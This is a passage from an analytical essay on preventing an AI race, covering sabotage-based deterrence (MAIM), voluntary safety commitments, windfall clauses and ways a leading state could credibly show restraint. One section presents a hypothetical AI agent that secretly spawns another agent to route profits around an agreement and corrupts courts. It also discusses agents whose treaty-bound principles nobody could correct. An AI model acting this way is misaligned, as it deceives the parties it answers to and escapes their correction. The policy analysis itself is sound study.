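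Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before anyone has won. The victim need not know who sabotaged it. This answers the objection, but it requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project early, agree roughly on what is forbidden, and be able to stop the project without starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can detect a dangerous AI project, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies had poor security in 2025. Intelligence agencies also need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI work. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute expresses doubt that great powers could identify the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.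 AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence strategy's proponents acknowledge.

Mistaken attacks could be common. Suppose one in five large projects is a bid for dominance, and spies raise the alarm about 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would then attack as many harmless projects as dangerous ones.

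Better security makes sabotage harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from everyone, but if they succeed, rival states may also be unable to tell whether sabotage is necessary.

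The red lines for AI may be unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable line. AI research becomes automated gradually, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The essay adds that waiting for full automation would leave almost no time to respond.

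Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, not days. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The comparison is not very reassuring, because an attacker can tell that blacking out a country would be provocative, but a government may not know how close its own companies are to automating research. Even with internal data, METR's Ajeya Cotra and Anthropic disagreed about how far Anthropic had got, and a foreign intelligence agency would know much less.

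*Refining MAIM* argues that sabotage would usually only delay an AI project. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other and slowed both programmes without stopping either, though the essay notes that the sample is small.

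Sabotage could still cause a valuable delay if it can be repeated. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and faces one attack every three months. If each attack has an even chance of destroying four months' progress, the project advances by an average of one month's work per quarter and takes about three years. If better security halves the attackers' chance of success, it takes about 18 months. A government that had only one good opportunity, perhaps because its methods stopped working once discovered, would cause far less delay.

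Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state may have little to lose by ignoring a threat of sabotage. Obeying means giving up its programme, which it would otherwise lose only if the sabotage worked. If success is worth 10, an attempt sets the state back 1 and sabotage works 80% of the time, the attempt is still worth 1 on average. To deter the state, something else would have to make a failed attempt worse for it.

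Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. They argue that protecting a project is expensive and leaves less for research, and that a state that insists on protecting one reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any government would continue once it expected a firm response. Their doubt is plausible for a state that thinks it can do without superintelligence, but less so for one that expects its rival to build it.

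Hendrycks and colleagues recommend escalating responses, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes and wider hostilities. A rival could back down at any stage. *Refining MAIM* objects that if the milder responses cause only delay, deterrence has to rely on the more severe ones, which carry the greatest risk of losing control of the conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, so it is better to give them agreed limits, gradual steps and ways to communicate. The temptation does exist without MAIM, but teaching governments to regard sabotage as normal self-defence could lead them to use it sooner, including against projects they have misunderstood.

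*Superintelligence Strategy* likens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less reassuring because the United States has since gone to war with Iran. A similar escalation with China would be more dangerous, since China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran does not.

The threat of sabotage would be most credible as a last resort within an agreement, because inspectors could identify breaches and the parties would already have agreed on what counted as one. *Refining MAIM* would place the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily than automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the more stable versions of MAIM would include verification. They think states would accept inspectors only because of the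 threat of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs inspectors to detect.

### Punish everyone, or only those who promised?

MAIM and the MIRI draft would both allow action against states that never agreed to hold back. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to compare sanctions on all unsafe behaviour with sanctions only on those who promise to be safe and then cheat.

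In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast in the main example. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. If the risk of disaster is 50%, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer gets | 51 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe developer gets | 76.2 | 38.5 |

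This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises in the model at the same speeds when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose to be safe without any sanctions. Below it, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, because the faster progress outweighs the occasional disaster.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy successful strategies. Sanctions slowed the offender down. In one version, the offender's competitor imposed them and was also slowed, and in another, an outside institution imposed them.

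Punishing all unsafe behaviour gave poor results in two situations. When competitors could punish effectively with little loss to themselves, they suppressed much of the risk-taking that is beneficial in the model when risk is low. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, unsafe behaviour remained common across much of the range where it did harm.

Voluntary commitments did better at both moderate and low risk. Before racing, two developers could agree to act safely, and either would then face sanctions for breaking the agreement. A developer that refused to commit could take risks without being punished, but developers willing to commit would also take risks when competing against it. At moderate risk, this made refusal unattractive, since two developers that committed each got a payoff of 51, while two that raced each got 38.5. At low risk, developers declined to commit,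 and nobody punished them.

The problem of leaving punishment to others also arises in the model, where some developers keep their own promises but do not take on the burden of punishing cheats. When punishment was inefficient, developers that promised to be safe and then cheated could survive in the population. If an institution imposes the sanctions, competitors avoid this burden, but the model does not cover who would pay for the institution or make it act.

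This model, like the one in *To regulate or not*, assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The recommendation to accept an almost one-in-three chance of disaster depends on that assumption. Developers in the model can also see whether a competitor has been unsafe, and Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to enforce the promises. Rival states have neither this visibility nor legal contracts to enforce their promises.

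When a product's failures mainly hurt its maker, the model is a good argument for punishing those who break promises and leaving alone those who made none. An agreement on a technology that endangers everyone also needs a way to pressure those who refuse to join. That pressure is easier to justify if it begins with denying them chips, and if the countries that would apply it have already accepted the same limits.

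## Whether a winner could be held to promises made before it won

Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes restrain a party only while others are strong enough to hurt it. A state or company that had won a race to superintelligence might be too powerful for others to hurt, and could then break its earlier promises with little risk of punishment.

A promise to share the prize could leave both sides better off than racing, if the winner could be held to it. Suppose two rivals are racing for a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to win, but there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so the race is worth 40 to each. If one stood down and the other built the technology carefully, the risk might fall to 2%. The builder could promise its rival 45 and keep 55, which would give them about 44 and 54 on average. But once the builder has won, it gains 45 by breaking its promise.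 Its rival can foresee this, so it races instead of standing down.

OpenAI's old pledge to help a careful rival also provided no way to hold the winner to its promises, since it relied on the rival's values to guide what the rival did after winning.

Ukraine accepted a promise of this kind in 1994. It gave up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but it traded leverage for a promise it could not enforce.

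### How a leading state might show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. The goal is to keep an adversary that expects to be trampled, rightly or wrongly, from starting a preventive war.

Their proposals mostly concern the government, although companies build the technology. Adversaries may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

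Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The country's intentions could also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people who have it. In their model, an adversary holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks once it puts the chance above 10%.

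That calculation assumes the United States is certain to gain a decisive lead, which a real adversary would doubt. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 60% chance that such a lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would abuse it. The overall chance of abuse is 15%, so the adversary attacks. If American reassurances lowered the last figure to 30%, the overall chance would be 9%, and the adversary would wait. Reassurance can therefore prevent a war even if it falls well short of proof.

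### Which signals would be worth anything

Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays.

| Kind of cost | When the United States would pay | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public vow | Only if it breaks its promise | Helpful, but probably too weak alone |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | At once, whatever it does later | Poor |
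| Instalment cost, such as a continuing expense | Later, whatever it does | Poor |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Among the more promising, but unfamiliar |

Sunk costs are weak evidence of restraint because an aggressive government has more reason to bear them than a restrained one. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units in a war, and an aggressive government there would gain 50 by taking advantage of its rival. A restrained government would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 60, since it would avoid the war and gain the 50 later.

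A promise made before winning works only if the winner would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If the United States won, its voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

Some measures could start soon. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they intend their AI to behave. Congress could demand more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. The wording would matter, because a law like the bill proposed in 2014, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, could miss an AI-enabled strike that involved no troops and was over in a day. New rules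 for AI weapons could also alarm adversaries, who might infer that such weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. This is plausible if an adversary is only unsure of American intentions, but less so if it is sure a decisive lead is coming, because the lead would weaken the anger of voters, legislators and foreign governments all at once.

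Patell and Guest therefore consider three more drastic mechanisms, which they admit are far outside normal policy. In the first, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a problem with ordinary deposits, where a government could wait to get its money back and then attack. But a deposit that looks huge now could be worth little to a country with powerful AI, and that country might retake the chips by force. The host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike two places at once. They also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, since AI cannot make more of them.

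The second mechanism is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up much of the arsenal, and both the owner and its enemies would have reasons to deceive the sensors. A weapon that stops working outside a set area would be simpler to build. The third mechanism would automatically disable important assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. A false alarm, which an enemy might try to cause, could then cripple a country that had kept its word.

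### Sharing the gains in advance

A rival may care less about the winner's intentions if it already owns part of the winnings. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. A developer can easily grant access to a model on its own computers, but it can withdraw that access just as easily. Handing over the model's weights is irreversible, but the recipient could misuse them or have them stolen.

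The best-known plan for sharing profits is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed it mainly to spread the benefits of AI and compensate people who lose their jobs. An earlier paper of the same name by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of the world economy.

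| Profits as a share of world output | Portion given away within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in total. If it had only a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would be about $650 million, even if the annual payments continued forever. Companies can therefore afford to sign early, but become less willing as the windfall gets closer.

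The clause might also reduce the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and finds that if companies sign before anyone has a clear lead, a clause can in theory secure full safety and leave every company better off on average. The gains are largest when the race is most dangerous. In practice, this would work only if the losers believed the winner would pay.

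A winner might be powerful enough to escape promises it made before it won. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might manipulate courts or lawmakers. They suggest giving those promised a share of the profits a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, argues that even honest English courts might fail to hold a company to the clause. If the company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, a judge might find future profits on that scale too speculative and award little. If a company owes 100, has a 60% chance of being ordered to pay in full if it refuses, and would spend 5 on lawyers, refusing costs it 65 on average, so it does better by refusing. According to the post,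 English courts are more likely to order a company to hand over unique shares than to enforce a promise of money.

Shares that the recipient already holds are better still, because a promise of shares requires the winner to act against its own interest after it has won. If the recipient already has the shares, the winner would have to act to take back their value, such as by issuing new shares to dilute the old ones or moving profits elsewhere. Other investors would often lose too, and would have their own reasons to sue.

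Cross-ownership could also make losing more bearable. If two rivals each owned 40% of the other, and the winner's business ended up worth 10 and the loser's worth nothing, the winner would get 6 and the loser 4. The advantage of winning would fall from 10 to 2. But antitrust regulators would have to accept such large stakes between competing companies.

Bostrom proposed a broader version in 2025, in which companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* reports his argument that this would be robust because it relies on long-tested property rights. That is a good reason to trust a company, but a weaker reason to trust the government that hosts it. Nexperia's Chinese owner could not stop the Dutch government from intervening, and a government with a decisive lead could cancel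 foreign shares. Shares sold early bind a winner most effectively when it still needs investors and courts.

### AI agents that keep their owners' agreements

Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on both windfall papers, has also argued that owners of AI agents will be hard to trust if the agents are free to ignore agreements. States and companies act only through people and other agents, so a promise means little if those agents will work around it.

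In his example, two firms consider an agreement to split the profits from AGI if both take certain safety measures. Neither signs, because each worries that the other will build an agent whose only aim is to raise the value of its owner's shares. That agent could create a second one that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the firm, so its partner would struggle to claim any of it even if it found out. The first agent might also corrupt the courts.

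O'Keefe proposes that both firms agree to use advanced agents only if the agents obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on themselves. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check how each firm trained its agents. If the firms ended up in court, neither could use AI unless the other had equal access to it. O'Keefe accepts that this would probably not be watertight.

Relying on law-abiding AI agents to hold a winner to its promises is attractive when the parties are companies, because a court and a government enforce the law that the agents obey. Governments, however, can change the law. In the United States, a new statute can override an earlier treaty in domestic courts, and many treaties let their members withdraw. An agent that strictly obeyed American law might therefore help the government abandon its promise, as long as the government followed the proper procedure.

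Developers could build agents that upheld a treaty even after their government had renounced it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes the winner's option of trampling others. Such a guarantee would be the strongest reassurance, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. The agents would also have to refuse to help build successors without the same restriction, and to avoid ordinary research that could lead to new weapons. Making the agents' principles permanent would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct one that turned out to be wrong or malicious.

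### AI systems as commitment devices

AI systems might eventually negotiate with one another and be better than people at proving they will keep a promise. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how they could do this.

| Method | How it would make a promise believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems inspect one another's code or reasoning | Modern AI is hard to interpret |
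| Shared arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether promises are sincere | Expensive, and may still misjudge |
| Network of trust | A system that both sides trust vouches for each | Needs some trust to begin with |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism acts when something triggers it | Too crude for complex deals, and can misfire |
| Delegation | An agent with different goals acts for its owner | Outsiders must verify those goals |
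| Reputation | Keeping promises brings future deals | Fails when the stakes grow |

Reputation is least useful for holding a winner to its promises. If the stakes rise over time, even a system that plans to cheat will be honest while they are low, so early honesty is weak evidence that it will keep its promises later. A system close to eliminating its competitors also expects few future deals, so it has little reason to protect its reputation.

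Greater intelligence may not be enough to understand another mind. Leskelä points out that researchers with some 86 billion neurons each had studied a worm with 302 for years and still mostly did not understand how its nervous system worked. An arbitrator might therefore have to rely on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Even if inspectors could read a system perfectly, it could have arranged a betrayal elsewhere before letting them inspect it.

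Even if a state could show its rival an AI system that would never help it attack, the rival would still need to know that nobody had altered the system since the demonstration. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and check that monitored chips were running that model.

They would have more trouble proving that the state had no other system. A model in a hidden data centre could violate every principle that the approved one followed, and smarter negotiators would not make it easier to find.

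### Better promises, better threats

Whatever makes a promise more believable can also make a threat more believable. Suppose a government demands a concession worth 4 from a rival and threatens damage worth 10, which the government would lose 2 by inflicting. The rival can refuse, because carrying out the threat would only leave the government worse off. If an automatic device is certain to inflict the damage after a refusal, the rival does better to concede. But if the rival has already bound itself never to concede, the device inflicts the damage, and the rival loses 10 and the government 2.

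Leskelä thinks commitment methods may still help cooperation more than threats. Many of them need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has no reason to go through a demanding process to confirm that the threat is real. Similarly, a kidnapper cannot get an enforceable contract to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they suit destructive threats better than complicated deals.

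This is only partly reassuring, because a country that inspects its rival's AI systems to verify a treaty cannot avoid noticing a threat built into them. Leskelä suggests that a shared arbitrator could refuse to certify extortion, which would help if the parties could agree on what counts as extortion.

Patell and Guest also warn that once the United States can bind itself, adversaries may press it for promises that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty. They leave open how to limit such demands. It would help to develop mechanisms, such as weapons that cannot cross a particular border, that work only for narrow promises.

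### Keeping rivals level instead

The alternative is to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, so that nobody has to trust a winner. Suppose a state would gain 50 by breaking a promise to its rivals. It keeps the promise while they are nearly its equals and could impose losses of 80 in return, but breaks it once its lead reduces those losses to 5. A balance of power keeps promises enforceable, though states still need to make them. It also removes the sudden shift in power that can provoke a preventive war.

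In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models one way to achieve this among companies. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit on research, they take 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If every developer instead immediately published its findings about capabilities, they would slow to the same pace without a limit, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

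Gan's finding seems to contradict the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which nearly level rivals are the most tempted to drop precautions. But in that model a small burst of speed can win the contest, which is why a close race is dangerous. A close race is much safer if nobody can keep an advantage.

Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late and hold some findings back. Whatever they published would also reach foreign rivals, and criminals and terrorists could use some of it. Each developer would be promising to share its next breakthrough, and the more important the breakthrough, the more tempting it would be to withhold. But rivals could punish an early breach, since they would not yet have fallen far behind.

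Coercion can also create a balance of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential components for chipmaking, until the leading country gave them its model weights. This would be harder if the leader were a group of countries that controlled the whole chip supply chain. Like deterrence by sabotage, it would also be risky, because the leader might doubt the threat and refuse.

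A leader will usually accept restraint more readily than balance, because under restraint it keeps its lead and only has to avoid abusing it. But because the leader keeps that lead, its rivals have less reason to trust its promise of restraint. Balance is the better aim where the leader can be persuaded, and the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* are more useful as insurance in case one side pulls ahead anyway. Shares are an intermediate option because a leader can hand them over without giving up its technology, but it has to do so while its rivals could still retaliate if it took them back.
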